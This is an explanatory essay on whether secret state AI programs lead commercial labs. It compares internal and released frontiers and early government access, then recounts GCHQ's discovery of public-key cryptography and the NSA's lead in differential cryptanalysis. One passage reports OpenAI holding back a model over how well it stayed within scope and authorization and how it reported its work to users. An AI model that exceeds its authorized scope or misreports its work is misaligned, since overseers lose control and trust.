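# Whether Secret State AI Programs Lead or Lag Commercial Frontier Labs

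## What counts as a lead, and which frontier it is measured against

Signals-intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ, are state bodies that intercept communications, break codes and hack networks. At times in the twentieth century they were years ahead of university researchers, and the public found out long afterwards. The most capable artificial intelligence of the 2020s comes from a few private companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They train general models, which learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, proving theorems, summarising documents and looking for ways into computer networks. States have also built narrow tools, each for a single job such as transcribing intercepted speech or finding software flaws. Outsiders cannot inspect a classified AI program,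 so they can only infer whether one has overtaken the labs, and two popular answers contradict each other.

Many people outside the AI field believe that governments, especially the US government, must have better AI than the public sees. The best support for this belief is that in the 1960s and 1970s the American military got most advanced technology first, and the NSA had more money for cryptography than anyone else, first pick of the mathematicians, and arrangements for learning about outside discoveries. An agency with a comparable lead in AI would hide it, so the lack of any public sign proves little.

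People who work in AI mostly reply that no government could hide a frontier program, because data centers and chip orders on that scale are hard to conceal, and so is the disappearance of several hundred sought-after researchers. They usually concede that an agency may well have small models for particular military jobs, or commercial models that it has tuned for hacking, and that it probably gets lab models with fewer restrictions than customers do. Someone who believes in a secret lead could take that concession as confirmation, because the two camps mean different things by "ahead".

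### Four meanings of "ahead"

A state can lead by knowing a result before anyone else, such as a theorem, an attack on a cipher or a training method. Finding it may take a few good people and little equipment. AI labs have had leads of this sort over one another. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris gives the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the rule before DeepMind published it.

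A state can lead by having a better model. Training a general model takes a very large computer running for months. Narrow tools take far less computing, so an agency could have the world's best transcription tool for one dialect without having a competitive general model.

A state can also have a better working system built on someone else's model, because the system includes the software that directs the model, the data it can consult and the money to run it at length. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives his guesses about what such additions made possible at the start of April 2026. He thought AI systems could often finish tasks that take the best human experts months, provided the work was easy to check and somebody supplied custom software and a great deal of computing. He also gave a 60% chance that, within six months,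 a carefully engineered setup around the best available model could create a working attack on one of the ten most important consumer programs, such as Chrome or iMessage, without human help, given $1 million of computing per target and no refusals by the model. An agency can supply all of these additions without training any model, and can add its own intercepted data and its stock of zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed).

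Finally, a state can get access to a model before others do. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models. According to America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, the order lets the government use a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies had agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework for government review, and that the administration did not plan to publish the text. During the early-access period the state is ahead of the public and most companies, but not the company that made the model. The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 is an example of access, and perhaps also of system-building.

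### Lead time

Lead time is the time between a secret program reaching a result and outsiders reaching it independently. Two dates fix it, as in this invented case:

| March 2021 | 18 months | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| An agency reaches the result in secret | Lead time | Outsiders reach the same result on their own |

If the agency declassifies its work in 2040, the lead is still 18 months. The other 17 years or so are how long it kept the work secret after outsiders had caught up, and popular accounts of secret science often confuse the two. A leak does not mark the end of the lead either, because outsiders who learn the answer that way have not caught up on their own, and nobody can then find out when they would have.

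For a program still under way, the closing date is in the future. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two gaps that can be estimated in the meantime. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the laggard's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's current level, and estimating it requires guesses about computing power, talent and the pace of research. Most published figures are backward-looking. They also jump whenever a new model changes the gap, because labs launch models every few weeks or months.

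Such measurements need models that testers can run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, can compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, with the closed models that companies sell. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index. No such figure can exist for a classified model. But a competent agency with enough hardware need trail the best closed models on sale by only about four months, because it can download the best open-weight model instead of training its own.

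### The released frontier and the internal frontier

Those four months are measured against the released frontier, the best models that outsiders can use, with or without restrictions. The internal frontier is the best models inside the labs, released or not. A state could match the released frontier, and so look to the public like the labs' equal, while researchers at the labs were already working with something better. A claim that a state has the best model in the world is a claim about the internal frontier, for which there is less evidence.

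Writers disagree about what "internally deployed" means. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count a model as internally deployed if a lab uses it for sensitive work such as AI research, whether or not customers can use it too. Earlier writers mostly reserved the term for models that nobody outside the company can use. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), companies use some models internally before selling them and never release others. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally first. For comparing a state with the labs, the relevant period is when only the lab's staff have the model.

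The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimated that as of early 2026, undisclosed models at the top companies were about two months ahead of the public frontier. The figure is plausible, but the institute offers no calculation for it and was arguing for a rule that would make companies disclose such models.

Shlegeris arrives at a similar number, but his estimate doesn't confirm it because he is measuring something different. He guesses that a job inside an AI company would give him about as much information useful for making AI safe as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Much of that information is about training methods and how companies behave. He thought insiders had little advantage left in knowing what models could do, because competition had pushed companies to release them soon after training.

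Greenblatt does address capability, which he measures by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, he put the best public models at a bit over an hour and the best internal ones at a bit under two. If those figures are taken as 70 and 110 minutes, the gap is about two-thirds of a doubling. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites the evaluation group METR as finding that horizons double roughly every seven months, which would make the gap four and a half months. If they double every four months, the gap is a little over two and a half. Greenblatt wrote before Anthropic announced Mythos and gave his guesses mostly without argument, so this conversion shows only that a gap of a few months is consistent with what one well-informed outsider believed.

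Dates for individual models are firmer evidence, though they measure different things. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that developers normally use models internally for weeks or months before releasing them.

| Model | What the interval covers | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | End of pretraining to release | About 7 months | Shlegeris |
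| o1 (OpenAI) | Earliest known existence to release | 10 months | Shlegeris |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Public announcement to release | 4 months | America First Policy Institute |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Internal availability to public announcement | At least 6 weeks | Maheshwari and colleagues |

The GPT-4 interval starts at the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training, when the model still needed months of work before customers could use it. The public knew about o3 throughout its interval but could not try it. For Mythos Preview, Shlegeris gives one month rather than six weeks. The o1 case is a reason for caution about insiders' assurances. In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the models inside the labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free, a remark the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. By Shlegeris's dating,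 OpenAI held back the work that became o1 for the first eight months of that year.

A company can also lengthen the gap by choice. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and with how it reported its work to users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so for nearly two months it had a finished successor that customers could not use, for reasons unrelated to capability. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) adds that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, so the internal frontier did not advance rapidly throughout that time.

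In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's documentation, which describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's first "externally released" model to reach the level OpenAI calls High for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open the possibility that an internal model reached that level earlier.

The strongest claim so far came a week after the release, in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on 24 November. More than two dozen unnamed sources told Mills that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's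 said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson said how large the gap was.

The sources are anonymous, and some of them want development to slow, which gives them a motive to stress the power of what they have seen. But part of their account has public support. Mills points to an Anthropic mathematician who presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, using an unreleased research version of Claude. He also cites an unreleased OpenAI model that helped prove hundreds of other results. Mowshowitz, who had not yet examined the Riemann result, called it a claimed proof. The evidence supports a gap of a few months through early 2026. The gap had probably widened by November, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

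Labs have commercial reasons to let the gap between their internal and public models keep widening. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a lab if kept private than if sold as a product that rivals can buy. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewees who clearly answered the question expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One interviewee thought that a lab would keep its largest model and sell cheaper ones trained on its outputs. But labs also need revenue, which gives them a reason to release models.

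Suppose a lab's staff have a model for two months before any outsider, and the government gets early access for the last 30 days. The government is then a month ahead of the next user and a month behind the staff. The America First Policy Institute points out that the executive order may give the government no access at all to a model the lab never plans to release. But one lab's staff do not normally get to use another lab's unreleased models, so a state with early access to several labs' models could make comparisons that no single lab can. That would give the state an advantage in knowledge even if it had built no models itself.

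### Which cases become known

The historical record of state leads is skewed because agencies have reasons to reveal some results and hide others. An agency that is ahead of the outside world keeps quiet while the advantage lasts, but may let its retired staff take the credit decades later. GCHQ's early work on public-key cryptography, for example, is famous because GCHQ did it first. An agency that spends ten years on a method when a university already has a better one has no reason to disclose the work, and few historians will ask about it.

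Secret programs can appear to lead far more often than they do if their successes are more likely to become public than their failures. Suppose agencies ran twenty secret research projects, of which three led the outside world and seventeen lagged or failed. If all three successes and one of the other seventeen became public, the state would appear to have led in 75% of its projects, when it actually led in 15%.

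For recent years, the public record is skewed in the opposite direction. An agency that pulled ahead in 2024 would probably still be hiding it, so the record would look empty whether or not such a lead existed. Labs, meanwhile, publicize their work to impress investors and recruits. Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mentioned insider leaks and a culture of boasting among the reasons capabilities become public. Comparing the known achievements of labs and agencies therefore means comparing a list that is months old with one that is decades old. Budgets, chip purchases, hiring and electricity use are better evidence about the present, since they leave traces whether or not an agency discloses them.

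## GCHQ and public-key cryptography, 1970 to 1997

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages both needed the same key, a string of digits that controls how a cipher scrambles a message. Somebody had to carry the key from one to the other by a safe route, which was expensive for an army with thousands of radios and impossible for two strangers. Public-key cryptography removes the need for a shared key by giving each person a public key, which anyone may use to lock a message, and a private key that unlocks it. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh compares the public key to an open padlock that Bob leaves at every post office, so that anyone can lock a box that only Bob can open.

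Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed in 1977 with RSA, a working scheme named after their initials. In December 1997 GCHQ announced that three of its staff had come up with both the idea and the scheme earlier, under the name "non-secret encryption".

### Ellis's proof that it was possible

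James Ellis worked in the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the part of GCHQ that protects Britain's own communications. According to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), the military asked him at the start of 1969 to look into the cost of distributing keys. Like everyone else, Ellis assumed that secrecy needed a shared key, until he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls. In that scheme, the listener adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, which he can do because he made it. An eavesdropper hears only the noise. The two parties share no secret because the listener takes part in the encryption.

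Ellis (1970) showed in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* that digital messages could in principle work the same way. He treated a cipher machine as a huge look-up table and imagined three such tables, M1, M2 and M3, with everyone, including the interceptor, having copies.

1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in M1 and sends the sender the entry found there, x.
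2. The sender uses x and the message p to look up an entry z in M2, and sends z back.
3. The recipient uses k and z to look up p in M3.

The interceptor sees x and z, but the entries in M1 are in random order, so recovering k from x requires searching the table. With 100-bit numbers, the table has 2^100 entries, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Recovering p from z without k requires a search of the same size. Nobody could build such tables, and Ellis claimed only an "existence theorem". A practical system needed mathematical functions that behaved like the tables, and GCHQ's mathematicians looked for them for three years without success.

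### Cocks's scheme

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973 with a background in number theory. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, mentioned Ellis's idea to him as a curiosity. Cocks solved the problem that evening, in what he recalls was half an hour. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says it helped not to know how many people had already failed.

*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) sets out the whole scheme in a few short paragraphs. The scheme relies on two large primes being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. The example below uses tiny numbers, and "mod 77" means the remainder after dividing by 77.

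1. The recipient picks two primes, P = 7 and Q = 11. P must not divide Q − 1, and Q must not divide P − 1. The recipient keeps them secret and sends out their product, N = 77.
2. The sender's message is 2. The sender raises it to the power N and keeps the remainder: 2^77 mod 77 = 18. The sender transmits 18.
3. The recipient finds a number that gives remainder 1 when multiplied by P and divided by Q − 1. That number is 3, since 7 × 3 = 21 and 21 mod 10 = 1. Swapping the roles of P and Q gives 5, since 11 × 5 = 55 and 55 mod 6 = 1.
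4. The recipient computes 18^3 mod 11 = 2 and 18^5 mod 7 = 2. The only number below 77 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2 itself, so that was the message.

It works because raising 2 to the 77th power gives the same result mod 11 as raising it to the 7th. Cubing that result gives 2^21, which equals 2 mod 11 because 2^10 mod 11 = 1. The same reasoning holds mod 7. An interceptor who knows only N has to find its factors, which is easy for 77. Cocks estimated that the work grows roughly as the fourth root of N, so a 200-digit N would take about 10^50 steps. The recipient's work grows far more slowly.

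RSA differs from Cocks's scheme in one detail, which Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. Cocks always used N itself as the power, while in RSA the recipient chooses the power and publishes it with N. With the same two primes, the recipient could choose 7 as the power, and the sender would compute 2^7 mod 77 = 51, which takes less work than computing a 77th power. The recipient would decrypt by raising 51 to the power 43, because 7 × 43 = 301 is one more than a multiple of (P − 1)(Q − 1) = 60. Ellis called the differences between the two schemes superficial.

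### Williamson's key exchange

Malcolm Williamson didn't believe Cocks's result and spent five hours at home looking for a mistake in it. He found a second method instead. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes a scheme that works like a box with room for two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second lock and returns it, the sender removes the first lock and posts the box again, and the recipient removes the second. Mathematically, each lock raises the message to a secret power, and the order of locking makes no difference.

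Williamson's next method was simpler, and gives two people a shared key for use with an ordinary cipher. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, described it for finite fields in general, but an example with ordinary remainders shows how it works. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 2 and 11. One person secretly picks 3 and sends 2^3 mod 11 = 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends 2^4 mod 11 = 5. The first then computes 5^3 mod 11 = 4, and the second computes 8^4 mod 11 = 4. Both now have 4, which neither of them sent. With large enough numbers, nobody knows a practical way to work out the shared number from the two that were sent. Diffie and Hellman published the same method, which is named after them.

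### Three lead times

| Result | At GCHQ | Outside | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea | January 1970 | First half of 1976 | 6 to 6½ years |
| The factoring scheme | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| The key exchange, from when Williamson thought of it | Autumn 1974 | By November 1976 | About 2 years |
| The key exchange, from his written note | 10 August 1976 | By November 1976 | 3 months at most |

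The first row gives a range because sources disagree on the date of Diffie and Hellman's first paper. Ellis's history lists it under a New York conference of June 1976, while Cocks's 2008 slides, *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, put it in January. The autumn 1974 date for the key exchange also comes from those slides, 34 years after the event. Ellis agreed that Williamson wrote the method up "much later than he thought of it", but no published document from 1974 contains it. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's Center for Cryptologic History, puts Diffie and Hellman's discovery of the method at around August 1976, the month of Williamson's note, so on written evidence alone the two sides reached the key exchange at nearly the same time.

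Of the 24 years for which GCHQ kept Cocks's note secret, the last 20 came after RSA was public.

GCHQ did not foresee the end of its lead. By July 1976, Ellis had known a practical answer for more than two years. That month, after Diffie and Hellman's first paper, he wrote in a classified paper that the two had little idea how to turn their concept into a working system. According to Bomgardner, they had one about a month later.

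### Doubts about the claim

All the early GCHQ dates come from papers that GCHQ itself released, at first only as retyped copies. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) reported the objection of Judith Field, chair of the British Society for the History of Mathematics, that CESG would not supply the originals, so historians could not check whether anyone had "improved" the wording or the dates. A longer version of the article quotes CESG's assurance that it had changed only the file format. Diffie, who had the most credit to lose, accepted that GCHQ's claim was probably right in substance.

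In March 2016 GCHQ published two of Ellis's 1970 reports to accompany its director's speech at MIT. The Aperiodical and *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto* (Baker, 2016) both reported this at the time. The scanned pages of Ellis's report on digital encryption are stamped SECRET, and their argument and wording match the retyped copy.

The NSA's files are better evidence, because GCHQ could not have altered them later. Bomgardner describes a memo of 15 October 1976 in which Andrew Arenth, of the NSA's communications security organisation, discussed Williamson's top-secret paper of 1974. The memo was written before Diffie and Hellman's main paper appeared in print and almost six months before RSA. Williamson's paper lists Cocks's note of November 1973 among its references. Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) relays a report from the website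 Cryptome that a secret NSA review of 1986 also cited all three men. No comparable evidence has appeared for the key exchange in 1974. The NSA now accepts British priority, although its *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* wrongly credits Ellis with the factoring scheme.

### Why GCHQ made so little of it

GCHQ took the discovery seriously. According to Cocks's slides, CESG studied how to build a system and preferred Williamson's method for engineering reasons. But the research was meant to save money on distributing keys, and Cocks told Chalkdust that in the 1970s public-key encryption would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow. Williamson roughly estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Researchers and companies outside GCHQ also had to wait for better computers. Cocks dates the first experimental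 hardware to about 1980 and commercial products to about 1985.

Besides cost, the lack of any proof that the method was secure held Williamson back. He thought that special hardware could reach the speed of a telegraph, but he admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption" and hoped that someone who knew more number theory would settle some of the details. Campbell points out that a university researcher could have put such questions to the best mathematicians anywhere, while Williamson could ask only colleagues with security clearance.

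GCHQ shared the work with its allies. Singh says that the NSA knew of it by the early 1980s, but Arenth's memo shows that the agency knew by October 1976. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, claimed that the NSA had found public-key methods itself in the early 1970s, but nobody has substantiated this. Campbell suspects that British ideas had reached the NSA and that Inman was "incompletely briefed". Arenth traced the method to Williamson, which would fit this explanation. LinuxSecurity, summarising an interview with Cocks and GCHQ's former chief scientist Ralph Benjamin, says that one motive for secrecy was to hide how closely GCHQ and the NSA worked together.

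The NSA's mathematicians saw publication mainly as a threat to codebreaking. In 1979 Robert Kibler warned in an internal journal that commercial devices might become harder to break and that the agency's technical advantage would "certainly be eroded".

Schneier (1998) gives a harsher explanation in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. He accepts that GCHQ found the mathematics first but argues that it never understood what it had. He writes that because armies pass keys down a chain of command and soldiers rarely need to talk securely to strangers, GCHQ did not see its discovery as a solution to key management and never thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

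Schneier is wrong about key management. Ellis's 1970 report opens with the difficulty of getting secret keys to their users and describes remote key setting as "one very profitable use" for such a system. Schneier seems to be right about signatures, although Cocks's scheme could have produced them. In the example above, only someone who knows the primes can work back from 18 to 2 (given primes of a realistic size), but anyone can check the answer by raising 2 to the 77th power. If 18 stands for a document, 2 serves as a signature on it. None of the four papers by Ellis, Cocks and Williamson mentions this use. CESG worried about authentication, and Cocks, in his slides, credits Diffie and Hellman's first paper with showing Ellis how to solve that problem.

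Governments turned out to need digital signatures too, so military hierarchy doesn't fully explain the oversight. A leading American designer of arms-control verification systems told Campbell that he first read about the idea in *Scientific American*. By 1986, American monitoring equipment around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan used RSA.

GCHQ missed the commercial uses too. Cocks says that in 1973 hardly anyone outside government used cryptography, and that he did not foresee how technology would develop. Managers first ruled out a patent because it would have revealed the method and because they doubted anyone could patent an algorithm. When Diffie and Hellman applied for one, Williamson wanted to go public to block them, but his managers refused. In 1996 the company that sold RSA products was bought for $200 million.

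Diffie heard rumours of the British work and visited Ellis in September 1982. According to Singh, Ellis finally told him that "you people did much more with it than we did." The remark is accurate, but Ellis may not have said it. The classified memo he wrote afterwards, as Bomgardner summarises it, describes him as admitting nothing.

GCHQ considered going public in 1984 but dropped the plan during the row over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the former intelligence officer Peter Wright. Ellis's history, written in 1987, stayed internal for another ten years. By 1997 CESG was responsible for communications security across the whole British government and wanted to be better known, according to its own introduction, reproduced in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (Peter, 1997). The occasion for the release was a conference talk by Cocks on a newer result, where GCHQ expected awkward questions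 about the past. Ellis died on 25 November, shortly before the release, which Schneier dates to 1 December and Campbell to 16 December. Blaze (1997) alerted other cryptographers on 16 December in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*.

Ellis needed a night's thought for his breakthrough, Cocks and Williamson needed an evening each for theirs, and none of them used special equipment. Because the work took so little time and equipment, GCHQ's lead was hard to keep. A handful of academics made the same discoveries without a leak or a large budget, before GCHQ had put its own version to any known use.

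## The NSA's lead in codebreaking mathematics and how it shrank

GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography while looking for a way to save money. Cryptanalysis, the breaking of ciphers, was core work for both GCHQ and the NSA, so a lead there ought to have lasted longer than the one in public-key cryptography, and the best-documented one did. The NSA and a team at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a method that works against many different ciphers, in the 1970s, but nobody published it until 1990.

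### How differential cryptanalysis works

These ciphers scramble a message in repeated rounds. In each round, the cipher mixes in some bits of the secret key, replaces small groups of bits with others from a look-up table called an S-box, and moves the bits to new positions. A single message is hard to trace through the cipher because unknown key bits enter at every round. In differential cryptanalysis, the analyst traces two messages at once and looks only at where they differ.

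The cipher mixes in the key with an operation called XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If two messages differ by 1011 and the cipher XORs both with the same key, they still differ by 1011, because the key flips the same bits in both. The attacker can therefore ignore the key at that step. The attacker can also predict how rearranging the bits changes the difference, because the cipher's design is public. Only the S-boxes make the differences hard to predict, and they do so imperfectly.

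Heys, in *A Tutorial on Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis*, uses a small S-box with four bits in and four bits out. These are all the pairs of inputs that differ by 1011:

| First input | Second input | Outputs | Difference between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1011 | 1110 and 1100 | 0010 |
| 0001 | 1010 | 0100 and 0110 | 0010 |
| 0010 | 1001 | 1101 and 1010 | 0111 |
| 0011 | 1000 | 0001 and 0011 | 0010 |
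| 0100 | 1111 | 0010 and 0111 | 0101 |
| 0101 | 1110 | 1111 and 0000 | 1111 |
| 0110 | 1101 | 1011 and 1001 | 0010 |
| 0111 | 1100 | 1000 and 0101 | 1101 |

Half of the pairs give an output difference of 0010. If the S-box hid differences perfectly, each of the 16 possible output differences would have a 1 in 16 chance. Heys builds a four-round cipher for 16-bit messages out of this S-box and attacks it as follows.

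1. The attacker gets the target to encrypt many pairs of messages, all with the same chosen difference.
2. The attacker works out the likeliest path for that difference. In Heys's example it passes through one S-box in the first round with probability 1/2, one in the second with probability 3/8, and two in the third with probability 3/8 each. Multiplying these gives 27/1024, so about one pair in 38 should follow the whole path.
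3. The path predicts the difference that enters the last round. Eight key bits matter there, which gives 256 possibilities. For each one, the attacker undoes the last round for every pair and counts how often the predicted difference appears.
4. The possibility with the highest count is probably the right one, because a wrong guess turns the last round into near-random bits.

Heys simulated the attack with 5,000 pairs. The correct guess produced the predicted difference 122 times, and the best wrong guess he lists produced it 68 times.

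### The numbers for DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the US government's standard cipher for unclassified data in 1977, and banks used it widely. It encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. Each round feeds one half of the block through eight S-boxes, XORs the result into the other half, and swaps the halves.

The best attack exploits that structure. Suppose that two messages agree in the half that enters the S-boxes and differ in the other half. The S-boxes then produce identical outputs for both, so the difference does not spread in the first round. The halves then swap, and the half that differs enters the S-boxes. The best choice of difference affects three neighbouring S-boxes, and the attacker needs all three to give the same outputs for both messages despite their different inputs. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*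 (Coppersmith, 1994) gives the chances as 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32. Their product is 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. If all three outputs match, the difference has still not spread, and after another swap the two messages again differ only in the half that does not enter the S-boxes.

Six repetitions of this two-round pattern cover twelve rounds, with a probability of (1/234)^6, or about 2^−47. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found ways to do without the pattern in the first and last few rounds, so twelve rounds were enough. The full attack in their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) needs 2^47 chosen messages, as expected from the probability, and then about 2^37 steps of analysis. Trying every key takes about 2^55 steps, with a known shortcut that halves the work.

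Nobody could use the attack in practice, because the target's own machine, the only one with the key, would have to encrypt 2^47 messages, or more than a million gigabytes. An attacker who instead tries every key can do the work on their own equipment. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1991) presented the first version of the attack, which broke DES reduced to eight rounds in under two minutes on a personal computer. That version took less work than trying every key for up to 15 rounds, but slightly more for the full 16.

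### What IBM knew in 1974

DES resisted the attack so well because its designers had expected it. IBM developed DES, with technical advice from the NSA, after a bank asked in the early 1970s for a way to protect messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The government published the algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a trap door in the S-boxes.

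Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, revealed in the early 1990s that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, calling it the "T attack", and had built the S-boxes to resist it. After talks with the NSA, the designers kept their criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the method and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

His list of criteria fits the claim closely. Under one rule, no more than 8 of the 32 input pairs with a given difference could produce the same output difference. Another rule dealt with three neighbouring S-boxes, which the team had recognised as an attacker's best option. The lowest probability the team could reach was 35/8192, for the same pattern that Biham and Shamir later used.

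Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own cipher, but Biham and Shamir's results support him. Reordering the eight S-boxes can cut the number of chosen messages needed to break DES from 2^47 to 2^38, and replacing them with random ones makes it very easy to break. Even changing a single entry can weaken it. Designers who knew nothing of the attack would have been very lucky to choose S-boxes, and an order for them, that resisted it so well. FEAL-8, a Japanese cipher of the 1980s that its designers described as better than DES in several respects, can be broken with about 128 chosen messages.

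The usual figure for the lead is 16 years, from 1974 to 1990. Parts of the method became public slightly before 1990. The cryptographer Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against an early version of FEAL in 1988, and Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES in 1989 without explaining it. The lead began by 1974 at the latest, but Coppersmith does not say when the NSA first knew of the method.

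A team at IBM also had the method, used it in a commercial product and agreed to keep quiet about it. IBM was therefore also 16 years ahead of the universities, and the NSA had no lead over industry. Someone who looked only at published papers would have missed what both IBM and the NSA knew.

### Linear cryptanalysis

When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he refused to answer. Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric soon presented a stronger one, linear cryptanalysis, at a conference in 1993.

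Linear cryptanalysis looks for simple relations between a cipher's input and output bits. In Heys's S-box, a substitution table, the last two input bits and the first and last output bits together contain an even number of 1s for only 2 of the 16 possible inputs. With a perfectly random table, the number would be even half the time. An attacker can link such biases from round to round and, given enough messages, use the overall bias to recover bits of the key.

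Linear cryptanalysis requires the attacker to know the messages but not to choose them, which makes the attack easier to arrange. The first version, in *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher* (Matsui, 1994), needed 2^47 known messages for the full DES. Matsui soon reduced that to 2^43 and carried out the attack on twelve computers. He recovered the whole key in 50 days, including 40 spent producing the messages. In *On the Complexity of Matsui's Attack*, Junod (2001) still considered it the most powerful attack on DES, and his experiments suggested that it took less computing than Matsui had estimated.

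DES had some protection against linear cryptanalysis because its designers had made sure that no single output bit of an S-box came too close to a simple sum of input bits. A stronger rule covering combinations of output bits would have helped more, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had not used one. IBM's designers could have made DES more resistant to the attack, so they probably didn't know about it. The NSA may not have known either, or it may have known and not told IBM. If it didn't know, a researcher at an electronics company had found an attack on the world's most studied cipher before the agency did.

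### The repair of SHA

The NSA showed in 1994 that it still had some kind of lead. It had designed the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as a federal standard in 1993. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short digest, and people digitally sign the digest instead of the message itself. The system fails if an attacker can find a collision, meaning two messages with the same digest, because a signature on one is then valid for the other. With SHA's 160-bit digests, finding a collision by blind search should take about 2^80 attempts.

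In April 1994 NIST announced that NSA researchers had discovered a flaw in their own formula while continuing to check it. That July, NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) said only that the flaw made the standard "less secure than had been thought". The corrected version, SHA-1, followed in April 1995, and people began to call the original SHA-0. The Federal Register notice (1995) said that the change improved security but did not explain how.

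Outsiders could see the change itself. SHA stretches each block of a message from 16 words of 32 bits to 80 words, making each new word by XORing four earlier ones. Schneier (1994) passed the correction on to other cryptographers in *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA*. The correction added a shift of each new word by one place, which makes changes spread to other bit positions. Without the shift, each bit of a new word depends only on bits in the same position in earlier words, so an attacker who changes the message in one position knows that the change will stay in that position throughout the stretched message.

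In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published a differential attack that exploits this weakness and finds collisions in SHA-0 in about 2^61 steps. Xiaoyun Wang in China had found an attack of similar strength the year before. If the NSA had discovered the same attack, its lead was three to four years. The NSA may have known a better attack, since *Collisions of SHA-0 and Reduced SHA-1* (2005) says that the 1998 attack only partially explains the withdrawal. Nobody outside the agency produced a collision until August 2004, when Joux found one using about 80,000 hours of processor time.

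In February 2005 Wang and two colleagues announced an attack on SHA-1 that took about 2^69 steps. Financial Cryptography's *Idle speculation* (2005), a blog post written within days, asked whether the NSA had known of the weakness all along. Either the NSA had left federal agencies relying on a hash function it knew to be weaker than advertised, or outsiders had, within ten years, found a weakness that the NSA had missed in its own design.

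### Skipjack, Dual EC and Flame

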